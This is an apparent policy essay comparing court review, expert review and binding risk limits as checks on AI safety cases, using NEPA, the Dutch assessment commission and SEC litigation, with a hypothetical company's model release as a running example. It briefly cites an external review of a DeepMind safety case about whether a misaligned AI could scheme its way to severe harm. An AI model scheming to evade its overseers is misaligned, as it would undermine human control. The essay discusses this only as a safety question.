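Frontier developers already employ safety researchers, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably help mainly by making others listen to them. Suppose Norwell plans to release Tern on June 1. In April, its biologist writes the memo saying that the novice trial is too short. The head of product replies that a longer trial would delay the launch until July. Without court review, the discussion may end there, because a delay would certainly lose a month of sales, while a weak trial might cause no harm.

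With court review, Norwell's chief lawyer also has a reason to read the memo, and can see that an opponent would show it to a judge first. Answering it in April is easier than explaining in court why nobody did. When Norwell trains its next model, it asks the biologist to help design the safety trial and schedules the trial for after training ends. The safety team has gained a say in the release date, even though nobody has sued.

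This story holds only if an opponent could get the memo. A federal agency must assemble an administrative record for the court, but a private company has no such duty unless a law creates one. Norwell could tell its biologists to raise doubts by phone instead of in writing. Court review would therefore need rules about which test results and internal objections a company must keep and hand over. Even then, as Selbst warns, the company would decide which tests to run.

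### Fear of being sued and fear of being wrong

The argument's weakest assumption is that someone afraid of being sued will try harder to be right. A lawsuit punishes an assessment that looks inadequate to a judge, and an assessor can fix how it looks without fixing what is wrong with it. Adding pages often costs less than doing a new study or changing the project. Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, argues that agencies often protect themselves from lawsuits by substituting quantity for quality, which produces long, expensive documents from which readers learn little.

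The threat of a lawsuit can also give the wrong people more influence over an assessment. *Allocating Power Within Agencies* (Magill and Vermeule, 2011) examines how administrative law shifts influence among an agency's staff. According to a review of the article in the online journal Jotwell, hard look review sometimes leads agencies to emphasize the science and sometimes strengthens lawyers at the expense of scientists. Taylor's mechanism depends on the first effect. If Norwell's lawyers take over the safety case, the biologist may be left to supply references for an argument the lawyers wrote.

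Defenders can reply that the two fears only need to overlap. Plaintiffs look for real mistakes because real mistakes help them win, and an agency is safest from the charge that it ignored an issue if it has considered that issue. Specialists hired to keep an agency out of court also bring their own professional standards. Stern and colleagues (2010) compared how different groups of Forest Service staff thought about NEPA. The teams that did most of the day-to-day work put more weight than other staff did on reducing environmental and social harm, and on avoiding litigation and appeals. So, at least among the people writing the reviews, concern about lawsuits did not replace concern about the environment. The line officers, who typically made the final decisions, cared most about efficiency and least about reducing harm.

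The finding fits Taylor's account, but it doesn't show that the threat of a lawsuit made anyone more careful, because people who care about the environment may choose that work. Scoring finished assessments, as a study of the Securities and Exchange Commission did, gives better evidence of whether the analysis improved.

The defenders' reply is most convincing about omissions, because agencies that have lost since *Seven County* have usually left an obvious gap. An assessor who follows the rulings will learn to address every objection on file, which helps if they would otherwise ignore some. They will also learn that a mediocre method with a reasonable explanation usually survives review. Norwell's biologist would get an answer to her memo, but the rulings alone would give the company little reason to run a longer trial if its lawyers could plausibly defend the short one.

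## The argument that lawsuits produce defensive paperwork

Skeptics of court review think the fear of a lawsuit mostly produces defensive paperwork, which helps an assessment survive in court but adds nothing to the decision.

The complaint is almost as old as NEPA. *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process* (Friesema and Culhane 1976) cites a 1972 conference paper with "Proliferating Paperwork" in its title, and quotes an environmental lawyer who complained in 1974 that agencies often wrote their statements after making the basic decisions. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality said that the EIS had tended to become "an end in itself," according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review* (Adelman and Glicksman 2017) traces the same debate back to works such as Bardach and Pugliaresi's *The Environmental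 Impact Statement vs. The Real World*, a late-1970s case study of the Interior Department.

### Why fear of a lawsuit adds pages

Karkkainen blames the defensive paperwork on NEPA's reliance on prediction. An agency has to forecast a project's effects, and such forecasts are always inexact, so an opponent can always find something to contest. The agency can't eliminate the uncertainty, but it can add more studies and references to support its forecast. Karkkainen thinks this explains why some critics call NEPA weak while others call it slow and expensive.

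In the *Seven County* opinion, Kavanaugh wrote that intrusive rulings had caused "litigation-averse agencies" to spend more time and write longer statements on future projects. If one agency loses because it left out a topic, others have a reason to cover it. The passage gives no data on length, so it is better evidence of what five justices believed than of why statements grew. A week later, Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit similarly wrote that agencies spend years producing thousands of pages "in an attempt to stave off litigation." She added that opponents rarely win in court but often get their way because developers can't afford the delay.

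In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) is more concerned with how requirements accumulate. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required agencies to give only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Judges later required them to answer all vital public comments, which Bagley says means all comments that a court might later consider vital. Agencies can't know which comments those will be, so it is safest to answer nearly all of them. Each new requirement may look reasonable, but together they can stop an agency from acting.

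Bagley accepts that procedures have benefits. He treats the choice of procedures as an optimization problem, in which a legislature must balance efficiency, legal rights and public accountability. People disagree about the right balance, and there is little good evidence on how most procedures affect it.

His main worry is that procedure prevents the government from regulating. This applies only partly to AI, because slowing Norwell down might be a benefit if Tern is dangerous. But if a regulator had to approve Tern's safety case, it might have to prepare for a lawsuit from Norwell as well as from Norwell's critics, because applicants can ordinarily challenge a refusal in court, as Kavanaugh notes. The regulator would then need defensive paperwork of its own.

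### What a missing topic costs

A sensible company might write pages that it knows are useless, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a court can review Norwell's safety case, and a remand would cost the company $20 million in lost sales and extra work. Norwell's lawyers notice that the safety case does not discuss whether Tern could help someone spread disease among honeybees. The company's biologists say this has no bearing on the decision, but the lawyers still see a 0.5% chance that a judge would remand the safety case because of the omission.

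The expected loss is 0.5% of $20 million, or $100,000. Covering the topic would cost $40,000. So Norwell covers it and comes out $60,000 ahead on average.

Now suppose the lawyers find 200 such topics, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a remand. Covering them all costs $8 million. If Norwell leaves them all out, the chance of a remand is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A remand costs $20 million however many omissions the judge finds, so the expected loss is about $12.7 million. Norwell therefore covers all 200 topics at five pages each, and the safety case gains 1,000 pages that nobody needs to read.

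Norwell gains less from covering a topic when many others are still missing. Covering just one of the 200 topics would reduce its expected loss by only about $37,000, because the other 199 omissions would probably get the safety case sent back anyway. Covering the last topic, when all the others are done, would reduce it by the full $100,000. A company that has already covered most topics therefore has a strong reason to cover the rest.

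Suppose judges then become more deferential, and the chance of a remand falls from 0.5% to 0.1% per omitted topic. The expected loss from one omission is now $20,000, less than the $40,000 cost of covering the topic. Omitting all 200 topics creates an 18% chance of a remand and an expected loss of $3.6 million, compared with $8 million for covering them, so Norwell drops all 1,000 pages. The break-even point is a 0.2% chance per topic, so a fairly small change in how judges behave could greatly change the document's length.

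The same calculation can also justify useful work. Norwell ran its trial with novices on an older version of Tern, and its lawyers might estimate a 10% chance of a remand over that, which would make the expected loss $2 million. Rerunning the trial would cost $500,000, so it looks worthwhile.

But Norwell has a cheaper option, which is to spend $40,000 on a written explanation of why the older results still hold. This might cut the chance of a remand to 1%. Rerunning the trial would then save at most another $200,000, which is less than the rerun would cost, so the company would write the explanation and not rerun the trial. It would have a reason to rerun the trial only if the explanation left the chance of a remand above 2.5%.

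The effect of court review depends heavily on what judges let pass. Ideally, they would overlook missing material about honeybees but not easily accept an excuse for testing the wrong model. The rulings since *Seven County* meet only the first of these standards, because judges who defer on questions of method are more likely to accept an explanation that took little effort. Greater deference could eliminate useful experiments along with useless pages.

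### Do agencies behave this way?

Friesema and Culhane had read several hundred impact statements and taken part in about 100 reviews. They found long bibliographies on subjects such as pesticides, but very little serious work on how projects would affect people. One agency estimated the economic benefits of a scenic road in New Mexico partly from a mail survey of merchants that had a 5% response rate. The Forest Service made an arithmetic error that overstated demand for a proposed development by 600%.

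Friesema and Culhane found no case, among the reported ones they checked, in which social effects were a major consideration. The calculation would predict this pattern, since agencies have little to gain in court from analysis that judges rarely examine. But there are other explanations. Friesema and Culhane point out that the people writing the statements had mostly trained in the natural sciences and that official guidance put less weight on social effects.

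Mortimer, Stern and colleagues (2011) give more direct evidence in *Environmental and social risks*, a study of how the Forest Service chose between a full EIS and a shorter environmental assessment. They found signs that the choice depended less often on the project's likely effects than on the threat of litigation, which document seemed easier to defend, and public and political interest. But in their analysis of court rulings, full statements did not appear any more defensible than assessments, so the agency may have done the extra work without gaining the protection it wanted. The 2025 appeals suggested that full statements were easier to defend, but there were few such appeals.

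Bixler, Bixler and colleagues (2016), in *Administrative and Judicial Review of NEPA Decisions*, reviewed 27 publications on legal challenges, mostly to Forest Service projects. Logging projects appeared more likely to face a challenge regardless of how the agency handled the review. Extra analysis might help the agency win such a case, but it probably won't prevent one. Many Forest Service employees seem to have agreed, since they generally believed challenges were outside their control.

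The review also contains evidence in favor of court review. One of the studies lists deeper and more rigorous analysis as one way to reduce legal risk. Another found that, between 1995 and 2004, challengers won 60% of the analyzed claims that cumulative impacts had been inadequately studied. It advised agencies to discuss cumulative impacts for every resource, support their claims with data and explain their reasoning, but said the analysis didn't have to be perfect. An agency that followed this advice would probably write a longer document, and some of the added material would be useful to readers.

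### Doubts, lawyers and symbolic compliance

Fear of a lawsuit can also make a document less candid. Suppose Norwell's biologist writes in a draft of the safety case: "One day is probably too short for novices to learn to use Tern, so the trial may understate the risk." Norwell's board needs to know this before it approves the release. But a plaintiff could use the same sentence in court to show that the company knew its evidence was weak.

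Norwell's lawyer could recommend a longer trial, but it would be cheaper to change the sentence to "The length of the trial reflects a balance of scientific and practical considerations." The new version is hard to attack, but the board learns nothing from it. The change protects Norwell only if the original draft stays out of the record, because a judge who saw both versions would want to know why the doubt was removed.

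The lawyer may be editing in good faith for the judge, the most important reader in a lawsuit. *NEPA for the 21st Century Papers*, a post on a forest policy blog, describes how a writer's target audience shifts "from the broader public to a judge." Forest Service teams also seem to face fewer challenges when they free someone from other duties to finish the documents, according to Bixler and colleagues. The reason could be better analysis or only better-organized files.

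An organization can also comply only symbolically, as many of the employers in Lauren Edelman's research did. The research on the Forest Service shows some signs of this. Leaders of review teams generally saw the review as closely tied to the decision, while the officials who made it more often treated the two as separate. Some of these officials had a particular outcome in mind from the start.

Public comment could be symbolic too. In a survey of more than 3,000 Forest Service employees who worked on NEPA, 90% said they involved the public to inform people and disclose information as the law required. Bixler and colleagues conclude that most did it because they had to, rather than to get suggestions for improving the project. At Norwell, the head of product might settle on a June 1 launch before the safety team starts writing. The team could then produce a complete and well-organized safety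 case with no real chance of changing the date.

None of this proves that lawsuits cause symbolic compliance. The Forest Service research has no comparison group of similar officials who didn't have to worry about courts, and officials can make up their minds in advance for many other reasons.

### Paper exercises without courts

Safety cases can turn into paperwork even when nobody expects a lawsuit. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, an independent British inquiry that reported in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paper exercise. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

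Defenders of court review can point out that the Nimrod safety case was flawed even though judges had no role in reviewing it. An opponent with access to the files would have had a reason to question the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Skeptics can reply that engineers already find it easy to write a safety case for a conclusion they believe, and that the threat of a lawsuit would give them another reason to make the document look complete. The Nimrod example doesn't settle which effect would be larger, but it makes it hard to blame courts for paper safety in general, or to assume that a safety case will be useful if lawyers aren't involved.

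Long environmental reviews have other causes too. Some of the length of the Utah railway's EIS came from responses to comments, which are a consequence of letting the public take part. Friesema and Culhane thought the published comments were valuable because they exposed weaknesses in projects and agencies' real reasons for wanting those projects. They also thought the process could make officials more sensitive to social and environmental concerns even when the science in the statement was poor. Bagley notes that agencies often adopt procedures much more demanding than the law requires, although an agency can drop its own procedures if they prove useless.

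Adelman and Glicksman found little evidence that NEPA litigation was out of control. On average, opponents filed fewer than 15 trial court cases a year over exemptions from review and fewer than 60 over environmental assessments. They filed about as many over full impact statements, but agencies complete only hundreds of those a year, so each one is much more likely to be challenged in court. Safety cases for the most capable AI models would probably face a similarly high risk, because there would be few of them and each would attract attention.

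Two-thirds of the NEPA cases in the study were against five agencies. If lawsuits were the main cause of long statements, other agencies would probably write shorter ones for comparable projects. The railway board is not among the five, yet it produced 3,600 pages. This is only one example, and fear of lawsuits may spread from one agency to another, as Kavanaugh suggests.

Karkkainen would keep the impact statement but require agencies to monitor what happens after a project begins and adjust their precautions if the predictions were wrong. NEPA doesn't require this follow-up, so when an agency avoids a full impact statement by promising to limit the harm, nobody can be sure that the promised measures worked. Bixler and colleagues report that planning under NEPA often uses up staff time and funds that could have gone to monitoring.

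For Norwell, follow-up might mean repeating the trial with novices six months after release, when people have learned to use Tern better, and checking whether customers are getting help that Norwell claimed in its safety case they couldn't get. A judge could tell fairly easily whether the company had done these things. But monitoring works best for harms that begin small. If the first clear sign that Norwell was wrong is an attack that kills a thousand people, the company needed a better prediction before release.

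## The arguments for expert reviewers or binding safety limits instead

A better prediction before release is useful only if someone can tell it apart from a worse one. Judges can notice that a chapter is missing or that a company tested the wrong model, but they often can't spot a bad inference. Suppose Norwell reruns its trial on the final version of Tern. None of the 30 novices who use Tern completes the laboratory plan, and neither does anyone who uses a search engine instead. The safety case concludes that Tern gives novices no dangerous help, and a judge would probably accept this because the record has no obvious gap.

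A statistician might not be reassured that all 30 novices failed. If Tern enabled one novice in 20 to succeed, the chance of 30 failures would still be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With a million customers, Tern could be dangerous even if it helped far fewer than one in 20. Advocates of expert review want reviewers who can catch this kind of mistake. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, challenges Google DeepMind's premise that a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm.

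### The Dutch commission

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA, or Commissie mer in Dutch) has been a standing body of expert reviewers since 1987, according to its *Our work in the Netherlands*. It reviews environmental assessments but does not write them or decide on the projects. For each case it sets up a working group with a chair, a secretary and several relevant experts, none of whom may have a role in the project. In 2013 it had a pool of about 300 experts from universities, consultancies and government agencies.

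The Commissie mer (2025) can advise on what an environmental assessment should cover before anyone writes it. It later checks whether the finished assessment contains everything the authority needs to give the environment full weight. Dutch law requires this check for government plans and programs, but the authority can choose whether to have it for individual projects. The working group visits the site, discusses a draft of its advice with the authority and the developer, and aims to finish within six weeks. The commission then publishes the advice on its website.

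Expert reviewers have an advantage over courts because they can give advice early. While Norwell is still planning its trial, a reviewer could tell the company that 30 novices per group are too few. A judge would see the problem only after the release decision, if at all.

The commission's advice isn't binding, and the authority makes the final decision. If essential information is missing, the authority can ask for a pause while the developer adds it. The commission posts its preliminary finding during the pause, so the authority can't use the pause to hide the problem.

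### What the reviews achieve

In 2012, the consultancy Berenschot studied the commission's influence for the Dutch environment ministry. Of the people it interviewed, 63% said the environmental assessment had influenced the final decision. After a negative review, authorities often did more research, partly because they feared facing the same objections later. These are the participants' own accounts, which may overstate how much the analysis mattered. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, analyzed studies of what environmental assessments achieve and found that the assessments played only a limited role in decisions about approval and design.

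In 2017, 70% of the assessments the commission reviewed had major shortcomings, according to NCEA's *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*. Authorities resubmitted half of these, and 80% of those were complete. So about 58% of all the assessments were complete in the end, as far as the commission knew.

The results have since become worse. Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its annual report, records missing information in 62 of 68 assessments, or 91%. Of 17 assessments that were resubmitted with additions, three were sufficient, compared with eight of 25 the year before, according to the *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026).

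After nearly four decades of expert review, Dutch authorities and developers evidently haven't learned to write complete assessments at the first attempt. The decline since 2017 is harder to interpret. The commission may have become stricter, and it now reviews many broad local strategies, which are often too abstract for anyone to assess their effects properly.

The figures suggest that the experts are demanding. By contrast, agencies did not lose outright in any of the 16 American appeals since *Seven County* that Danko and colleagues counted. The comparison is rough, because judges see only the disputes brought to them and ask a narrower question. Still, a company that can satisfy an American judge might have much more trouble satisfying expert reviewers like the Dutch ones.

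### Who pays, who grants access and who listens

In the Netherlands, the authority, not the developer, pays for the review. This keeps the commission from depending on the developer for income, but the authority may also want the project to go ahead. In March 2025, the newspaper *Trouw* accused the commission of giving in to pressure from Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport.

A government can also shrink a reviewer's role without abolishing it. Mandatory advisory reports by the NCEA fell from 187 in 2013 to 71 in 2015, after changes in the law (NCEA, *Annual report 2015*). Expert review also attracts some of the same complaints as lawsuits. *Don't Shoot the Messenger* (Arts and de Vries, 2023) found that Dutch politicians blamed environmental assessment for cumbersome planning, while professionals took a more nuanced view.

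American AI companies have agreed to something much weaker than the Dutch system. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves
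- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- a committee of the company's board that receives the auditor's reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before the standards are in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

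An auditor hired by a company has a reason to keep that company happy. Auditors also ask a narrower question than safety case reviewers do. An auditor could confirm that Norwell's content filters block what Norwell wants them to block without ever asking whether 30 novices are enough.

Reviewers need access as much as money. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the Google DeepMind safety case. The company clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also lacked supporting documents such as a hazard analysis, if any existed.

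*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* contrasts this limited contact with the work of METR, an outside evaluator that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. But a reviewer who gets better access through a company's goodwill could lose that access by criticizing the company harshly. It may therefore be reluctant to do so, much as the Environmental Protection Agency seems to have been reluctant to offend other agencies.

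A company can also ignore its reviewer, because the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms similarly. If Norwell's auditor found a serious problem, Norwell's own board would decide what to do next.

Dutch authorities have more to fear, because opponents can go to court. Dutch law originally set no penalty for skipping an assessment. In a 2002 volume from the Netherlands Commission for EIA, Marcel Soppe and Steven Pieters credited the system's success mainly to judges, who could suspend or cancel a decision and cost the developer time and money. Judges could also check the commission's work, with help from a separate group of experts. The Dutch system is therefore good evidence for expert review backed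 by courts, but not for replacing courts with expert review.

### The case for a binding limit

Even excellent reviewers may leave the public unprotected if nobody has decided how much harm is too much. Joseph Sax, an early critic of NEPA, argued that a process without a standard of acceptable harm changes nothing. That is probably an overstatement, since some agencies have redesigned projects to avoid writing a full EIS, but the objection also applies to safety cases. Norwell chose its own risk limit of one in a million per year. If a better trial put the risk at one in 200,000, the company could raise the limit to one in 100,000 and still produce a complete, well-reasoned safety case.

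One substantive test, common in British safety law, requires a company to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable." The company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. Regulators often combine this with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost.

Suppose Norwell estimates the added risk of a biological attack at one in five million per year. Checking the identity of customers who ask about virology would halve that risk and cost $500,000 a year. If an attack would kill a thousand people, the checks would prevent 0.0001 deaths a year on average. At $10 million per death prevented, they are worth $1,000 a year. The cost is 500 times the benefit, so Norwell can skip the checks.

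If an attack would kill a million people on average, the same checks are worth $1 million a year, twice what they cost, so Norwell has to introduce them. If the average toll were 200,000, the cost would be two and a half times the benefit, but Norwell would probably still have to pay because the test deliberately favors safety. The test therefore requires an estimate of how many people an attack would kill, because a limit that refers only to attacks that kill "a thousand people or more" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

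An AI version would have to settle several other questions:

- **Baseline.** If a rival already sells an equally capable model, Norwell could say that Tern adds no risk. The rival could say the same about its own model.
- **Number of models.** A hundred models that each add one in a million per year together add about one in 10,000.
- **Uncertainty.** Norwell's best estimate might be one in five million, with a plausible range that reaches one in 100,000. Whether Tern passes depends on which figure the law uses.

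The choice of measure also matters, because a limit can draw attention away from harms that have no limit of their own. In the 2002 volume, Jules Scholten described a proposal for new limits on the danger from aircraft crashes around Schiphol. One proposed measure was the total weight of aircraft likely to crash near the airport in a year. The commission objected that this number would stay the same if every flight went over Amsterdam. Group risk would have shown the difference, but the assessment left it out on the grounds that no official standard for it existed.

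The assessment also claimed that the risk to individual residents would not rise, because a 65% reduction in risk per flight would offset a threefold increase in flights (3 × 0.35 = 1.05). It gave no support for the 65% figure. Norwell could just as easily use an optimistic estimate to meet a strict numerical limit.

### Can anyone write the number?

Critics reply that nobody can yet write a defensible limit for AI. Observation can't establish whether Tern's risk is one in five million or one in 50,000. Even the harm is hard to define. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm," and the company had written elsewhere that society should decide the question. The outside reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

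Supporters of limits can answer that the company will set the number if the law doesn't. They could also propose limiting something easier to measure than risk. For example, a law could forbid the release of a model if, in a trial of a set size, novices who use it outperform novices with a search engine by a set margin. This would prevent Norwell from choosing both the test and the passing score, though it wouldn't measure the chance of an attack.

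A regulator could also decide case by case. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve frontier training runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. They could later block a release until further tests or safeguards satisfied them.

Belfield would use the amount of computing power in a training run to decide which models need this scrutiny, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Computing power, like the weight of crashing aircraft, is easier to calculate than the danger it is used to estimate. But Belfield concedes that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

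### Combining experts, courts and limits

A legislature could combine judges and experts by telling judges to defer more to a safety case that has passed independent review. The highest Dutch administrative court already does something similar. In a 2013 case about a provincial road, the commission had asked the province either to assess a route south of a town or to explain why it wasn't a reasonable alternative. The province studied two southern routes and found that one would not achieve the project's goal and that the other would do more environmental damage than its preferred northern route. The court sided with the province because the challengers couldn't show that these findings were wrong.

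Conditional deference could give Norwell a reason to run a better trial, which fear of a judge alone did not. Suppose a remand would cost the company $20 million, and a favorable review would cut the chance of a remand from 15% to 5%. The review is then worth $2 million to Norwell. If the reviewers won't accept a written excuse for the small trial, Norwell can spend almost $2 million on a larger one and still expect to save money.

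The reviewers would have to be independent enough to deserve deference. If Norwell could choose and pay them, it could buy protection from lawsuits, and judges might treat the existence of an audit as proof of its quality, as they did with the compliance offices that Edelman studied. The Dutch safeguards would help because the commission publishes its advice and a court can ask other experts to check it.

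Supporters of court review could probably accept more deference from judges if critics could still sue a company that skipped the expert review or ignored its findings. Skeptics would also benefit, because a company that had satisfied a panel of biologists would have less reason to write about side issues such as honeybees for a judge. Advocates of expert review would have to accept that judges would enforce it.

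Supporters of binding limits would insist that a favorable review can't excuse a risk above the limit. Until such a limit exists, they might accept a regulator with the power to refuse approval. But a favorable review could make that power harder to use. In 2010, the highest Dutch administrative court ruled that a municipality hadn't properly justified its refusal to allow a pig farm whose assessment the commission had found adequate.

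## Whether court review raises the measured quality of assessments

Supporters of court review predict that assessments will get better once judges can reject them, while skeptics predict that they will mostly get longer. Researchers can test both predictions.

Agencies' record in court can't show whether review improves assessments, because that record depends on the judges as well as the documents. Page counts can't show it either. Clean Air Task Force (2026) found that impact statements for energy projects became modestly shorter after Congress set page limits in 2023, but the analysis in a shorter statement may be better or worse.

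A good test would need someone outside the courts to score assessments from before and after judges began reviewing them, ideally without knowing which were which. It would also need a comparison group of assessments that judges didn't review. Suppose experts score AI safety cases out of 20, and the average rises from 8 to 12 in a state that introduces court review. If it rises from 8 to 11 over the same years in a similar state without court review, court review probably accounts for only one of the four points. The other three would come from something that improved safety cases in both states, such as better testing methods.

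### The SEC loses in court

The closest thing to such a test comes from financial regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, must consider how its rules affect competition, efficiency and investment. Courts have interpreted this as a duty to weigh costs and benefits. Executive agencies must write a regulatory impact analysis (RIA) of the costs, benefits and alternatives for their most important rules, and a White House office reviews it. As an independent agency, the SEC doesn't go through that review, so judges were among the few outsiders who could reject its analysis.

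Between 2005 and 2011, the D.C. Circuit ruled against three SEC rules. The first required most mutual funds to have an independent chair and a large majority of independent directors. The court faulted the SEC for not considering what this would cost the funds and for refusing to assess an alternative that two of its commissioners preferred. The SEC readopted the rule after a week of deliberation and lost again. The second rule brought certain annuities under federal securities law. The SEC claimed this would increase competition, but it hadn't assessed how much competition already existed under state law.

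The third case, *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), concerned a rule requiring companies to include some shareholders' board candidates in the voting materials they send to investors. The court vacated the rule for seven reasons. Some were omissions, such as failing to estimate what companies would spend to comply. But the judges also questioned the numbers the SEC used in its calculations and its interpretation of conflicting academic studies. This review was much tougher than what *Seven County* now allows under NEPA, so any lesson from the SEC case is about a demanding form of court review.

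In March 2012, the SEC's general counsel and chief economist issued guidance to staff, citing the rulings as one reason. Staff now had to explain why a rule was needed, describe the situation without it (the baseline), discuss reasonable alternatives, analyze the costs and benefits, and involve economists from the start. The SEC employed 30 financial economists with PhDs in 2011 and 73 in 2015, and its chief economist began reporting directly to its chair. Taylor had described something similar at the Army Corps of Engineers, where NEPA gave environmental specialists a place inside the agency.

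### What the scores show

*Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable* (Ellig 2016) compared seven SEC rules from 2010 and 2011 with seven from 2013 to 2015. Six of the later rules were "major" rules with large economic effects, and the seventh was a smaller rule about credit ratings.

The scoring system came from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. It awards up to five points each for the analysis of the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. One point means a perfunctory statement, three means a reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects, and five means a complete analysis that includes at least one "best practice." Two more scores measure how well the agency explained its use of the analysis, but they don't count toward the total.

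| Average score | SEC, 2010–2011 (7 rules) | SEC, 2013–2015 (7 rules) | Executive agencies, 2008–2013 (130 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Alternatives | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Benefits | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Costs | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Total (out of 20) | 4.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| Any explained use of the analysis | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Explained role of net benefits | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

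The SEC's average total score nearly doubled. The later rules were also longer and drew more public comments, but after Ellig controlled for differences of this kind, the improvement was still about 4.3 points.

The highest score, 13, went to a rule on money market funds, which many investors treat as a safe place for cash. Investors could redeem their shares at a fixed price, usually $1, even when the underlying assets were worth less, so those who left first passed their losses on to everyone else. The SEC's economists found that reforms from 2010 would not have stopped one large fund from falling below $1 a share in 2008. The SEC then required certain institutional funds to trade at their actual value. It exempted funds that invest mainly in Treasury securities, because investors tend to move money into them during a crisis. The analysis seems to have influenced this rule.

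Much of the improvement elsewhere came from adding missing material. The earlier rules had barely mentioned a baseline. The later ones described current conditions, but only one projected, even partially, how its market would change without the rule. We would expect this if judges are good at noticing omissions.

The SEC did not get better at explaining how net benefits (benefits minus costs) affected its decisions. It rarely quantified enough of the benefits and costs to compare the alternatives. Its discussion of uncertainty also remained weak, with the average score for uncertainty about benefits rising only from 0.6 to 0.9 out of five. The same weakness would be serious in a safety case like Norwell's, where the risk could plausibly be as high as 50 times the best estimate.

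### What else could explain the improvement

The new guidance and the new economists are an alternative explanation to the courts only if the SEC would have brought them in anyway. It might have, since Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the SEC's own inspector general had also been pressing it to improve. The budget of its economics division grew from $20 million to $42 million in three years, and a legislature could fund that kind of increase without letting anyone sue.

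Scores rose only after the SEC had changed how it wrote rules, which suggests that losing in court was not enough by itself to raise them. The three rules that the D.C. Circuit rejected averaged 5.3 points, and the next seven averaged 4.4, so the SEC apparently learned little from its first two defeats. Three of those seven came out in the months after *Business Roundtable* and averaged 4.7, though staff had probably done much of the work on them before the ruling.

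The sample is small, and the later scores range from 5 to 13. Without the money market rule, the later average falls to 7.5. One of the creators of the scoring system scored all 14 rules, and Ellig doesn't mention any attempt to hide which group a rule belonged to. The Mercatus Center is generally skeptical of regulation and favors more economic analysis, so the result suits its views. But the center made the scorers' notes public, so critics can check them.

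The comparison group has problems too. The 130 executive branch rules show what level other agencies had reached, but not whether those agencies were also improving. According to The Regulatory Review's *Systematic Study Shows Improvement in SEC Economic Analysis*, they were proposed rules, whereas the SEC's were final and could draw on public comments. The SEC, for example, based its estimate of compliance costs for an executive pay rule on figures from ten large companies that had commented. This difference may make the SEC look closer to the other agencies than it was, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the SEC's earlier and later rules.

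The SEC may also have dropped the rules whose benefits it found hardest to demonstrate. That could raise its average score without any improvement in its analysis of the remaining rules. Several legal scholars had predicted that *Business Roundtable* would make major new rules harder to issue.

Ellig chose the most recent rules available in early 2016, so the sample also misses the first rules issued under the new guidance. One of these was a September 2012 rule on "conflict minerals." According to Ellig, two critics, Schwartz and Nelson, found that the SEC gave no estimate of the rule's benefits and greatly overstated its costs. They thought the SEC had felt obligated to produce a number. If they are right, fear of a lawsuit led the SEC to publish a figure that made its analysis look more complete but left readers worse informed.

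Even with these problems, chance or a generous scorer is unlikely to explain such a large rise across all four parts of the analysis. Most plausibly, repeated defeats in court, along with pressure from Congress, pushed the SEC to hire economists and involve them earlier, and the economists improved the analysis. Ellig concludes that court review is likely to improve agencies' economic analysis in general, but one agency's response to unusually strict judges is weak evidence for that.

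### Whether better analysis wins in court

Fear of a lawsuit gives assessors a reason to do better work only if better work helps them in court. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) tests whether it does, using 126 important rules that federal agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later finalized. Trained evaluators had already scored each rule's regulatory impact analysis from 0 to 20 using the Mercatus system. Courts later overturned at least part of 23 of the rules, or 18%.

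Overall, rules with better analysis were no more likely to survive in court. But agencies had explained how the analysis affected their decisions for only 53 of the 126 rules. For those rules, each additional point of quality was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance that a court would overturn part of the rule, and an improvement of one standard deviation (about 2.8 points) with a 10.5 percentage point lower chance. For the other rules, quality made no detectable difference.

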